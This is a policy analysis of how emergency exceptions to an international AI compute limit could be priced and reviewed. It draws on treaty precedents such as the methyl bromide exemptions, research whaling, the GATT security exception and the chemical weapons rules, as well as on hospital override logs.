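These figures are invented, and the true rate of false claims would depend on how the parties treated them. Even if a claim has only a 17% chance of being genuine, approvers should grant it if helping in a real emergency does at least about five times as much good as granting a false claim does harm. They might accept that risk for a narrow medical model, but probably not for a run that could produce a dangerous general-purpose system.

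A second check helps this much only if it is independent of the first. If both relied on signatures from the same type of chip, a state that had broken into the chip could pass both. Approvers would do better to compare chip records with evidence from another source, such as the company the AI attacked.

Deterring nine in ten false claims works about as well as one check, without rejecting any true claims or using up time in an emergency. The parties therefore have good reason to make false claims unprofitable before anyone submits one.

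### Why an exception should have a price

Economists and political scientists have studied a similar problem in trade agreements. A government promises to keep its tariffs low, but a surge of imports may put it under strong political pressure to protect an industry. Most trade agreements therefore have an escape clause, which lets a government suspend a concession without breaking or leaving the agreement.

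*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two countries that negotiate an agreement and then set their trade barriers each period, as political pressure in each country changes unpredictably. Without an escape clause, a government under severe pressure raises its barriers, the other country retaliates, and cooperation may collapse. An escape clause lets the government raise its barriers for that period if it pays a penalty agreed in advance, and then return to the agreement. The other country tolerates this because it may want to do the same later.

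If the penalty for using the clause is too low, governments use it all the time and the agreement achieves little, but if the penalty is too high, a government in serious trouble abandons the agreement instead. A prohibitive penalty is equivalent to having no clause. In the model, the countries choose a moderate penalty, and governments pay it without being forced to because paying preserves their reputation for cooperating.

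An escape clause can also make an agreement easier to reach. Rosendorff and Milner draw on an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that states bargain harder over an agreement's terms when they expect it to last, because they will be bound by them for longer. The original terms matter less if states can later escape them temporarily by accepting a known penalty. Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal, who study how states design international institutions, conjecture that agreements are more flexible when the future is more uncertain and when the parties find it harder to agree on how to divide the gains. Rosendorff and Milner's results support both conjectures.

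A compute limit would face both problems. The parties cannot predict the next epidemic or the next advance in AI, and a fixed limit might suit the country that is ahead when they sign. But some arms control agreements, including the Strategic Arms Limitation agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, had no escape clause of this kind. A tariff is also easier to reverse than a training run, because the trained model still exists after the permission to exceed the limit ends.

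The other parties may also be unable to see how serious an emergency is. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies agreements in which each government has private information about the political pressure it faces. Similarly, a state that reports a rogue AI in its own data centre knows more about the emergency than the approvers do. The approvers can still make the exception burdensome enough that only a state in a real emergency would want to use it.

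### Which prices would work

Let *V* be the value of the exception to a state in a real emergency, and *c* its price. The state will use the exception only if *c* is less than *V*. A state making a false claim gains *G* and pays the same price. It also has a chance *q* of being caught, in which case it pays a penalty *F*. A false claim is therefore worth *G* − *c* − *qF*, and it does not pay if *c* is greater than *G* − *qF*. The price works if it satisfies both conditions:

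*G* − *qF* < *c* < *V*.

Suppose the exception is worth 100 to the health ministry in a real epidemic and 30 to a government with no emergency. The approvers catch half of false claims and impose a penalty of 20 on each one they catch, so the expected penalty is 10. Any price between 20 and 100 then makes a false claim unprofitable while leaving the exception worthwhile for the ministry. At a price of 50, the ministry gains 50 and a false claimant loses 30 on average.

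In practice, the price should probably be near the bottom of this range. Using the exception in a less serious but genuine emergency might be worth only 40, and a price of 50 would deter a state from doing so. A state in an emergency could also break the agreement instead of using the exception. If breaking it were worth 60 after the other parties had retaliated, the ministry would use the exception only at a price below 40. Rosendorff and Milner warn about this kind of abandonment, and avoiding it reduces the workable range to between 20 and 40.

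The parties might prefer to charge honest states nothing and rely on a severe penalty for false claims. With a 50% chance of detection, a penalty above 60 would deter the cheat in this example even if there were no charge for the exception. But approvers sometimes make mistakes. If they wrongly judged one honest claim in ten to be false and the penalty were 1,000, an honest state would lose 100 per claim on average, the full value of the exception to it.

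A state may also claim one exception in place of another because it is cheaper. Rosendorff and Milner point out that governments can use trade measures against allegedly unfair imports as a cheaper substitute for the formal escape clause. If the parties to a compute limit charged less for medical exceptions than for defensive ones, a state that wanted a stronger military model would have a reason to describe its project as medical research. The approvers would have to restrict what the finished model could do, as the bounded permit tries to, rather than rely on the stated purpose.

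### When no price works

The calculation changes if extra computation could bring a decisive advantage over rivals. Suppose that a false claim is worth 1,000 instead of 30. With the same detection and penalty, the price would have to exceed 990 to deter it, but the health ministry would not pay more than 100, so any price high enough to deter a false claim would also deter the honest state.

Even an unlikely decisive advantage can greatly increase the gain from a false claim. A 10% chance of an advantage worth 1,000 adds 100 to that gain, raising it from 30 to 130. The price would then have to be above 120, which is still more than the ministry would pay.

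If the real emergency is an attack that threatens a state's survival, the exception may also be worth 1,000 to an honest claimant. A price between 990 and 1,000 would work in theory, but nobody could estimate the values accurately enough to find it. In practice, prices can separate true from false claims only if a real emergency makes the computation much more valuable than usual. This is more plausible for a specialised medical model than for a general-purpose system that would help its owner at any time.

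Increasing the penalty does not solve the problem either. At a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 1,800 before any price below 100 could deter a gain of 1,000. By the time the other parties tried to collect the penalty, the cheat might be strong enough to refuse to pay. Finke notes that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, but that it is uncertain whether they will. A government that expected to dominate its rivals might care little whether they would trust it again.

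The parties would do better to reduce the gain. If they could stop a dishonest run before it finished, a cheat who was caught would gain nothing. The lowest price that deters a false claim would then be (1 − *q*)*G* − *qF* instead of *G* − *qF*. With a gain (*G*) of 1,000 and a penalty (*F*) of 20, a price below 100 would work once the chance of catching the cheat in time (*q*) was above about 88%. At 99%, the parties would not need to charge anything.

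### Prices suited to computation

A government that uses the escape clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade must negotiate compensation with the affected exporters or accept equivalent retaliation. Charging money for computation would work poorly, because a rich state could pay. The parties could instead attach conditions that an honest claimant can accept more easily than a cheat. The assessments below apply the pricing condition to the two kinds of emergency.

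| Condition | Effect on a false claim | Cost to the health ministry | Cost to a state under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allowances for rivals | Reduces the gain | Low | Very high if the attacker gets one |
| Observers on site | Reduces the gain if they can stop the run | Low | High if they reveal its defences |
| Shared results | Reduces the gain | Low | High if the attacker sees them |
| Deletion of the model | Reduces later gains | Moderate | High while the threat lasts |
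| Loss of later allowance | Only punishes | Moderate | Small compared with defeat |

**Equal allowances.** If the ministry got permission for 3 × 10^24 FLOP, every other party could receive the same amount, so a false claim would bring much less advantage over rivals. Aarne and Petrie suggest equal limits on inputs such as training compute as one way to preserve the balance of power, but they point out that a state with more chips could still improve its methods faster. The allowance would also be less useful to a state with fewer chips, since 1,000 H100s would take five times as long as 5,000 to use it up.

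The main drawback of equal allowances is that one emergency could lead to several dangerous runs. If five states each used the allowance and every run had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 4.9%. States that wanted a higher cap might also approve a doubtful claim to get the allowance themselves. Equal allowances therefore make most sense for small increases, where the parties worry more about falling behind than about the model itself.

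**Observers.** Inspectors from rival states could watch an emergency run and check that it matched the application. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories, with one person from each major bloc always on site. For an emergency run, the observers would need the power to stop the computation, for example by withholding the next part of its compute budget. If they could only report afterwards, a cheat would be more likely to face a penalty but would still have the finished model.

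The health ministry should have little to hide from inspectors beyond its patients' records. A government building a defence against another state would be much more reluctant to let them in. It might accept observers from neutral countries or let the chips send out only signed statements, but neither would reassure a rival as much as sending its own inspectors.

**Shared results.** A false claim is also less attractive if the claimant cannot keep the results to itself. A ministry would lose little by publishing its vaccine designs, and would probably want to. Sharing the model is harder. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would not run a new model until its developer had shared it with certain other parties, but say this would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model. They think it more likely that states would expect one another to share, perhaps for a reasonable price.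 Secure chips could then let the recipients use the model privately while preventing them from extracting its weights or removing its safeguards.

Sharing the model would reduce the claimant's advantage, but more parties would then have a powerful model. In an epidemic, the parties could share the treatments and keep the model in one place. A state under attack could not safely share its defensive model with the attacker, who could use it to look for weaknesses.

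**Deletion.** Erasing the model after the emergency would be a useful addition to other conditions but a weak safeguard by itself. It would prevent the claimant from using the model indefinitely, but it would not erase discoveries, computer code or weapon designs that the model had already produced. The claimant could also train a smaller, permitted model on its answers. Inspectors could not prove that no copy existed elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie warn that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, so deletion would work only if every enclosure that had held the weights had remained secure.

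**Loss of later allowance.** The parties could deduct the extra computation from the claimant state's later allowance. If the agreement caps only the size of each training run, there is no total allowance to deduct from, so they would have to lower the state's cap for a time. For instance, after an emergency run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the state might have to keep its runs below 5 × 10^23 FLOP for two years. This would discourage trivial claims, but the state would keep whatever it had gained.

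The parties could at least make this penalty harder to escape by committing the claimant to it before the emergency run began. Aarne and Petrie suggest that owners could use chip enforcement to make binding commitments for a limited time. The claimant could load the later, lower cap onto all its chips as a condition of receiving the permit, so nobody would have to persuade it to accept the cap afterwards. The commitment would not restrict chips whose locks the claimant had already broken, or stop it from using what it had learned from the emergency model in work below the cap.

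## What became of exceptions in earlier regimes

Nobody has tried these conditions on computation, but farmers, drug makers, whalers, trade ministries, weapons laboratories and hospital staff have worked for years under rules with exceptions. Their records are relevant to the fears that an exception to a compute limit will become the usual way to cheat, and that a safe exception will be too slow or burdensome to use in an emergency.

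### Methyl bromide: one gas, two exemptions

Methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests and weeds in soil before planting, also destroys ozone. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, agreed to end its production and import in developed countries by 2005 and in developing countries by 2015, with an exemption for "critical" uses. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* requires a government seeking this exemption to determine that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative. The government must also keep use and emissions as low as it can, draw on existing stocks first, and show that somebody is working on alternatives.

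Each year the government nominates a tonnage for each use, a committee of experts assesses the request, and all the parties decide together. The committee works under the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). These figures for developed countries come from TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), except that the parties' final approval for 2025 came later:

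| Year of use | Tonnes nominated | Tonnes approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 86% |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 84% |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 80% |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 100% |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 92% |
| 2020 | 34 | 34 | 100% |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 100% |

Canada made the last request, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The parties approved it in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* and noted Canada's commitment not to ask again for 2026. Approvals for developing countries also fell after their own deadline, from 333 tonnes for 2015 to 19 for 2023. No government nominated any use in 2026, according to TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026).

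The exemptions shrank mainly because governments asked for less, rather than because the experts refused requests. Requests fell by 84% between 2005 and 2011, while in most years up to 2013 the parties cut the requested tonnage by only 14 to 20%. Governments asked for less partly because growers had found other fumigants and ways of growing plants without soil, and partly because the procedure encouraged smaller requests. The committee started from the last approved amount, and the parties had agreed that consumption should not rise again except in unforeseen circumstances. A government that wanted an exemption also had to submit a strategy for doing without it.

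The exemption worked much less well at first. In 2004 the Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group, complained that countries had already cut their use of methyl bromide to 30% of the 1991 level and that the American request would raise it again. According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, the parties authorised the United States to use 37% of its baseline in 2005, the first year of the ban. American users took 7,170 of the 9,553 tonnes available to them, or about 28% of the baseline. Yet American companies held almost 13,000 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the whole exemption, even though the criteria permit new production only where stocks fall short. Over two decades the developed countries received exemptions for about 60,000 tonnes, nearly two-thirds of it in the first three years.

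Gareau, a sociologist, argued in 2010 that the criteria had shifted from the needs of society, which governed earlier exemptions for other ozone-destroying chemicals, to the market performance of particular users. The wording supports this, since a strawberry grower can meet the test of "significant market disruption". An AI developer could meet an equivalent test for computation just as easily, so exceptions to a compute limit would need criteria that refer to lives or public safety.

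The Protocol also exempts methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which kills pests on traded goods such as logs and fruit. This exemption has no cap or end date, and governments don't have to nominate uses. Reported consumption was still about 8,000 tonnes in 2024. The North American Plant Protection Organization says annual use has been fairly stable at around 10,000 tons for more than 25 years.

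Some users also moved under the easier exemption. Only the United States classes soil treatment for nursery crops as quarantine use. Other countries treated it as an ordinary controlled use and phased it out. TEAP reports that American nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes in 2009, though the amount seems to have fallen since. The Canadian nursery, meanwhile, had to justify its last 2.85 tonnes to all the treaty's parties.

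The two exemptions make an unusually good comparison because they cover the same chemical under the same treaty, but review and caps may not explain the whole difference. Importing countries sometimes require fumigation. Trade has also grown, so NAPPO thinks use per unit of trade may have fallen. However, New Zealand cut its quarantine use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, so much of the earlier use was evidently convenient rather than necessary. It made the cut by using other treatments, by changing its rules so that each fumigation needed less gas, and partly by having ships fumigated on arrival in India.

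An American application round takes up to three years, which is too slow for an emergency, so the parties created a faster route in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*. A country facing an emergency may use up to 20 tonnes as soon as it notifies the secretariat. Experts then judge the use against the normal criteria, and the next meeting of the parties can give guidance, including on whether 20 tonnes is the right limit. Twenty tonnes was about 0.1% of the tonnage approved for 2005, so even a false claim could do little harm. The nearest equivalent for computation is the small, immediate release that could accompany a delayed permit. It would have to be small enough that the parties could tolerate misuse, since they would discover it only afterwards.

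### An export licence that almost nobody used

Under a compulsory licence, a government lets a company make a patented medicine without the patent owner's consent. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, permits such licences but originally required the maker to supply mainly its own market. A country with no drug factories therefore gained little, because it had no local manufacturer to license and a foreign company with a licence could not export enough to it.

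The WTO's members agreed on an exception in 2003. According to the Boston University Global Development Policy Center (2025), it followed a dispute in which the drug industry and rich countries, especially the United States, strongly opposed South Africa's lawful use of the existing rules. The exception became Article 31bis of TRIPS, which took effect on 23 January 2017 (Knowledge Portal).

The importing country must tell the WTO which product it needs and how much. The exporting country then licenses a manufacturer to make only that amount. The manufacturer must mark the medicine to keep it from being diverted to richer markets, publish details of each shipment, and pay the patent owner. Each requirement addresses a reasonable concern about abuse.

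In July 2007 Rwanda notified the WTO that it wanted to import 260,000 packs of a combined HIV drug from Apotex, a Canadian company. The first shipment left Canada 14 months later, and a second followed in 2009. Igbokwe and Tosato (2023) count this as the only successful use of the WTO mechanism for exporting drugs made under a compulsory licence. Medicines Law & Policy (2023) had recorded 172 instances since 2001 of governments using any of the public-health flexibilities in TRIPS. Governments were therefore willing to override patents, or at least to threaten it, when they did not have to go through a second government's procedure.

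Biolyse, a Canadian company that wanted to make Covid vaccines for Bolivia, never got an export licence, although the pandemic should have suited the exception well. Inside U.S. Trade's *Bolivia invokes compulsory license for COVID-19 vaccines under TRIPS* reported that Bolivia had notified the WTO that it intended to import vaccines. But Canadian law allows export licences only for medicines on a set list, and Covid vaccines were not on it. *Canada's Political Choices Restrain Vaccine Equity* (2021) describes how this requirement, the first step in the Canadian procedure, had held Biolyse up since March 2021. Canada was arguing at the same time that the WTO did not need a broader waiver of vaccine patents.

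Other obstacles were legal and political. *TRIPS Flexibilities and Access to Medicines* (2022) finds that virtually every WTO member has a law for domestic compulsory licences, but many lack one for exports. It also cites persistent political pressure from other members. Medicines Law & Policy adds that in 2003 many countries gave up the right to import under the mechanism, though some kept it for national emergencies only.

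Even if the procedure had worked, it might not have produced many more vaccines. Biolyse would still have needed the original manufacturer's know-how, or time to develop its own, and then regulatory approval. The exception may have had some value despite being used only once, because a government can sometimes get a lower price just by threatening to use a licence. But it took 14 months to deliver HIV drugs, so it was unlikely to help much against a new virus.

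A compute permit could repeat the problem with the Canadian list. If the health ministry could apply only for diseases that the approvers had already listed, it could not apply for an unlisted disease, which is when it would most need the permit. The bounded permit described earlier also has many conditions, on chips, data, weights, observers and logs. Each seems reasonable by itself, but the approvers would have to rehearse the whole procedure to find out whether a ministry could complete it in time.

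### Whales killed for research

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) stopped commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. Member states' annual commercial catch fell from 6,727 whales to 669 in two years, according to Hakai Magazine. But Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets any government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, and the government itself sets the number and the conditions. The IWC's scientists can criticise a research programme but cannot stop it.

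Japan had killed 840 whales under such permits in the 31 years before the moratorium, about 27 a year. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, a campaign group's briefing for the IWC's 2009 meeting, counts 8,715 minke whales killed in the Antarctic alone since then, about 400 a year. The timing suggests that the permits became a substitute for commercial whaling. Japan had formally objected to the moratorium, which would have left it free to continue commercial whaling, but it withdrew the objection under American pressure and immediately announced a research programme.

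The programme's annual target for Antarctic minke whales rose from about 300 to 400 in the mid-1990s and 850 in 2005, when Japan added fin and humpback whales. In the 2007/08 season Japan killed 912 whales in all its research programmes. The convention requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable, so the meat was sold and the income helped pay for the next expedition. Under the pricing condition for an emergency exception, this amounts to a negative price, because using the exception brought in income.

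Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2014, by 12 votes to 4, that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme did not qualify as research under Article VIII. The Court compared the programme's design with its stated aims, without judging whether Japanese officials were sincere. It found, among other things, that Japan had hardly considered non-lethal methods and that killing about 3,600 minke whales had produced little published science. This test is useful because it needs no evidence about motives. An approver could likewise ask whether a 3 × 10^24 FLOP run makes sense as a way to design a vaccine.

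The judgment came 27 years after the research programme began, and its effect was limited. Japan skipped one Antarctic season and then started a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales. In 2015 it declared that the Court could no longer hear cases against it about living resources of the sea. Japan left the IWC in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, but stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

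Even with this exception, the rule still had some effect. IWC's *Total catches* shows that Japan took 1,941 minke whales in the Antarctic in the 1985/86 season, more than twice the highest target of its later research programmes. After leaving the IWC, Japan set a quota of 383 whales for 2020, compared with about 640 a year under its last research permits. The exception may have kept Japan in the agreement for three decades, as supporters of flexible treaties would predict, but its membership did little for the whales in the later years.

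### Seventy years of restraint in trade

The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) limits tariffs and other trade barriers. Article XXI lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken during war or another emergency in international relations. The article requires no permission or compensation and sets no cap or time limit, so on paper it is the least constrained exception of all.

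For about seventy years, governments rarely used the security exception in trade law. In one unusual case, Sweden limited shoe imports in 1975, arguing that it might need its own shoe industry in a war. Other governments were sceptical, and Sweden dropped most of the restrictions in 1977. *Security Exception in WTO Law* describes a "culture of restraint". Each government presumably expected that if it cited security to protect an ordinary industry, others would restrict its exports on the same ground.

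The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* points out that no dispute panel of GATT or its successor, the WTO, had interpreted Article XXI, GATT's national security exception, until 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking goods in transit. Russia answered that it alone could decide whether the exception applied. Of the other governments that gave an opinion, only the United States agreed, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* (2019). The panel decided that it could check for itself whether there was a war or an emergency in international relations. It left Russia to define its own security interests in good faith, provided that the measures had some plausible connection with them. Relations between the two countries since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency, and Russia won.

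In 2018 President Trump put tariffs on steel and aluminium, including imports from allies, citing national security. Alexander (2023) explains that the American government has long regarded such decisions as "self-judging". In December 2022, WTO panels rejected that defence in complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, and in a separate case about the labelling of goods from Hong Kong. The Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions* reports that the United States appealed. But the WTO's appeal body had lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019, because the United States had blocked new appointments, so the rulings never became binding.

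The rulings did not restore governments' earlier restraint in using the exception. In 2025 the United States raised its steel and aluminium tariffs to 50% and used the same domestic security law to tax imported cars. Panels decided no cases on the exception in the seven decades before 2019, then four sets of disputes in four years. Disputes are only a rough measure of use, because a government can invoke the exception without facing a complaint, but the change is too large to be an artefact of the measure.

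Supporters of self-judgement can fairly say that an exception with almost no formal safeguards worked for longer than most treaties last. But restraint depended on states expecting others to show it too, and a single powerful government could end it within a few years. Review helped distinguish Russia's claim from the American one, but only after the measures had been in force for years. A state that has trained a forbidden model would lose even less from a late ruling than one that has collected a tariff.

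### Defensive work with banned weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids states to make or keep chemical weapons. Defenders still need small amounts of real nerve agent to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. The convention therefore makes an exception for "protective purposes", which it limits to purposes directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons (treaty text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention).

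Under the exception, a state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, listed in Schedule 1, at any time for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes combined. WTO's *International export regulations and controls* adds that the state may transfer them only to other parties, which may not pass them on. Most production must take place at a single small-scale facility. Another part of the treaty text from NACWC allows other approved facilities to make up to 10 kilograms a year each for research or medicine. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for these purposes need not declare anything, but this exemption does not cover protective work.

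A state must describe a new small-scale facility to the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), 180 days before it opens, and must then accept inspections. The state also reports each year on its protective programme, which has its own section in the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). Fewer than 30 facilities worldwide typically make Schedule 1 chemicals under these rules. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons before it destroyed its declared stockpile, and may now keep at most one tonne for permitted purposes.

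There is no public sign that any state has expanded a declared defensive facility into a weapons plant, but that doesn't mean every state has obeyed the convention. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, and Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. An assassin needs only a tiny quantity, so a one-tonne cap that stops armies from stockpiling can't prevent such attacks. Novichoks were also missing from Schedule 1 until 2019, when the parties amended it for the first time in the convention's history. States then needed guidance on how to declare work on the newly listed chemicals, which OPCW (2020) provided.

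The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 makes the same kind of exception but sets no numerical limits. It bars states from keeping germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The convention has no inspectorate, and the annual exchange of information among states, which began in 1987, is voluntary in practice.

Soon after signing this convention, the Soviet Union greatly expanded a secret biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many of them for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was only in 1992 that the Russian government admitted to the programme.

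The Soviet government was lying about a programme that no reading of the convention allowed, not stretching a vague exception. A numerical cap and a declared site would therefore have changed little without inspectors. With inspectors, a cap would have made the lie much harder to keep up, because they could have measured the anthrax in a fermenter without having to guess what it was for.

A cap on quantity also works less well in biology than in chemistry, since a laboratory can grow tonnes of bacteria from a few cells. A trained model is more like the bacteria than the nerve agent, because anyone who has the weights can copy them at almost no cost. Limits on where the weights may run would therefore have to serve the purpose that the one-tonne cap serves for chemicals.

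### Overriding the lock on hospital records

Hospital software usually shows patients' records only to staff whose jobs require them. A doctor in an emergency department may need the record of an unconscious stranger immediately, so the software often has an override. The user gives a reason, the record opens, and the system logs the event for a later audit. This is the closest of the six cases to chip enforcement, because a machine blocks the action and an exception has to unblock it.

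Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital system that relied heavily on overrides. Staff used overrides so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. Auditors could not check the logs properly because there were too many entries and staff often picked a standard reason or typed one that explained nothing. Later research in Norwegian hospitals also found that staff used emergency access extensively in everyday work, and that reviewing even a few per cent of the entries would take a lot of work.

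Frequent overrides quickly become hard to review. If hospital staff used the override 10,000 times a month and an auditor needed five minutes to check each use, checking them all would take more than 830 hours a month, the work of five or six people. If the hospital checked only 1% of the entries, an employee who looked up a neighbour once out of curiosity would have a 99% chance of escaping notice. These figures are invented, but a large hospital could easily exceed them.

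Most of the staff were probably using the override for legitimate work, not snooping. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, argues that care is often unpredictable and hard to express in strict rules, so clinicians must be able to override them. For example, a nurse covers for a colleague or a patient moves to another ward, but the software still has yesterday's assignments. The override becomes routine because the rule keeps blocking ordinary work. Rewriting the rule would remove most of the need for the override, whereas making the override harder to use would delay treatment.

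A compute limit could go the same way if the cap were low enough to stop common medical research. Approvers who signed permits for harmless projects every week would soon stop reading them closely, and a dangerous request would not stand out. Broad exemptions for ordinary science would keep use of the emergency procedure rare, so approvers would continue to review each request carefully.

### The cases side by side

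The methyl bromide and weapons cases each contain two different exceptions, so the table has eight rows.

| Exception | Who decides | Quantity cap | Expiry | Outside review | Cost to the user | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, critical use | All parties | Yes, for each use | Yearly | Experts, beforehand | High: evidence, research, reports | Fell from 16,050 tonnes to 2.85 |
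| Methyl bromide, quarantine | Each state | None | None | Reports only | Low | Still about 8,000 tonnes a year |
| Medicine exports | Importer and exporter | The notified amount | With the licence | Notice to the WTO | Very high | One successful use |
| Research whaling | Each state | Set by the state | Set by the state | Advice, then a court | Negative: meat sales | Routine for three decades |
| Security in trade | Each state | None | None | Panels, years later | Possible retaliation | Rare until about 2018, then frequent |
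| Chemical protection | Each state, within limits | 1 tonne | None | Inspectors | Moderate | Small and stable |
| Biological protection | Each state | No figure | None | Almost none | Low | No barrier to a secret Soviet programme |
| Hospital override | The individual user | None | With each access | Occasional audits | A few seconds | Routine |

Only the critical-use exemption and the exception for chemical protection stayed small or shrank while remaining usable. Both have a numerical cap that the user cannot set alone, and an outside body checks the figures. Unlike the critical-use exemption, a state's chemical defence laboratory needs no vote, so prior approval of each use does not seem essential when the cap is low and inspectors can enter the building. For a run like the ministry's, this favours a fixed emergency allowance inside a monitored data centre, provided that the allowance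 is small enough to be tolerable even if the user is dishonest.

Yearly expiry probably mattered too. A government that wanted methyl bromide had to make its case again every year, against a baseline that kept falling. The quarantine exemption never lapsed, so nobody had to defend it. Japan's research whaling permits also covered limited periods, but this didn't restrain the whaling, because the government that wanted the permits renewed also granted the renewals.

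Exceptions were used routinely where users decided for themselves when to invoke them and faced few consequences for doing so. In the whaling and hospital cases, people could invoke the exception almost freely, and it became part of normal work. The trade exception was different for most of its history. Governments decided for themselves when to invoke it and faced no formal penalty, but they rarely used it because they feared that others would do the same. That fear restrained governments only while the largest economies shared it.

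Medicine exports show that strict safeguards can also do harm. Critical-use applicants faced heavy paperwork too, but they had industry associations behind them, the same procedure every year, and months or years to prepare. Rwanda and Bolivia each needed a foreign government to act under a law it had hardly ever used. The number of safeguards caused less difficulty than their unfamiliarity and the number of separate governments and companies that had to cooperate. A compute permit might be needed once in ten years, so without regular rehearsals it would resemble a medicine export licence much more than a critical-use nomination.

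### Where computation is different

Each tonne of methyl bromide does roughly the same damage, and the damage heals. The gas breaks down in the atmosphere within about a year. TEAP reports that its concentration fell as emissions fell, until the remaining quarantine uses slowed the decline. The parties could therefore be generous in 2005 and strict later without lasting harm. Whale populations and tariffs can also recover, though whales take longer. But stricter approvals the following year would not remove a model that had already escaped or leaked.

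A compute regime would have to start with the restraint that the ozone regime reached only after a decade, because the worst single use of computation matters more than the total. Governments submitted more than 140 critical-use nominations to the ozone regime for 2005. If a compute regime began by approving that many forbidden training runs, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 76%. Cutting the number of runs to one a year later would not reduce the risk already taken.

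A compute exception also creates different incentives. A farmer with an exemption might sell more strawberries, and a steelmaker protected by a tariff might stay in business, but neither could use the advantage to escape the treaty's control permanently. Trade retaliation works because the violator will still need its trading partners next year, but a state expecting a decisive advantage from AI might not. The weapons treaties are therefore a better guide to a self-judged compute exception than the long restraint in trade law. Under those treaties, the state that most wanted an advantage did not invoke the exception.

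Computation should be easier to control than methyl bromide in one respect, because sealed chips would leave a complete record of each licensed run. TEAP thinks countries may hold about 1,000 tonnes of methyl bromide in stocks that nobody has to report, and it cites research that found unexplained emissions of 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year in China. However, a hidden data centre full of older chips would be as invisible to regulators as undeclared methyl bromide.

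The sample also limits what anyone can infer. The cases are famous, some because the exception failed. Researchers write more often about whales killed under research permits than about clauses that work without attracting attention or that nobody invokes. Treaties that governments refused to sign because the exceptions were too narrow have no record of use. Eight exceptions are also too few to separate the effects of a cap, a deadline and a review, especially since the critical-use exemption had all three.

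Governments also did not choose these designs at random. They may have accepted strict review of methyl bromide because most of them had already decided to give it up, and insisted on judging their own security in trade because they would never have accepted anything else. If so, the strict rules were partly a result of governments' restraint, not its cause. Comparing the two methyl bromide exemptions reduces this problem, since the chemical, the treaty and most of the governments are the same, but governments left quarantine use uncapped because they thought they would go on needing it. If the great powers wanted a compute exception as badly as they want freedom to act on their security, adopting the critical-use procedure would not make them as restrained as countries that were ready to give up methyl bromide.
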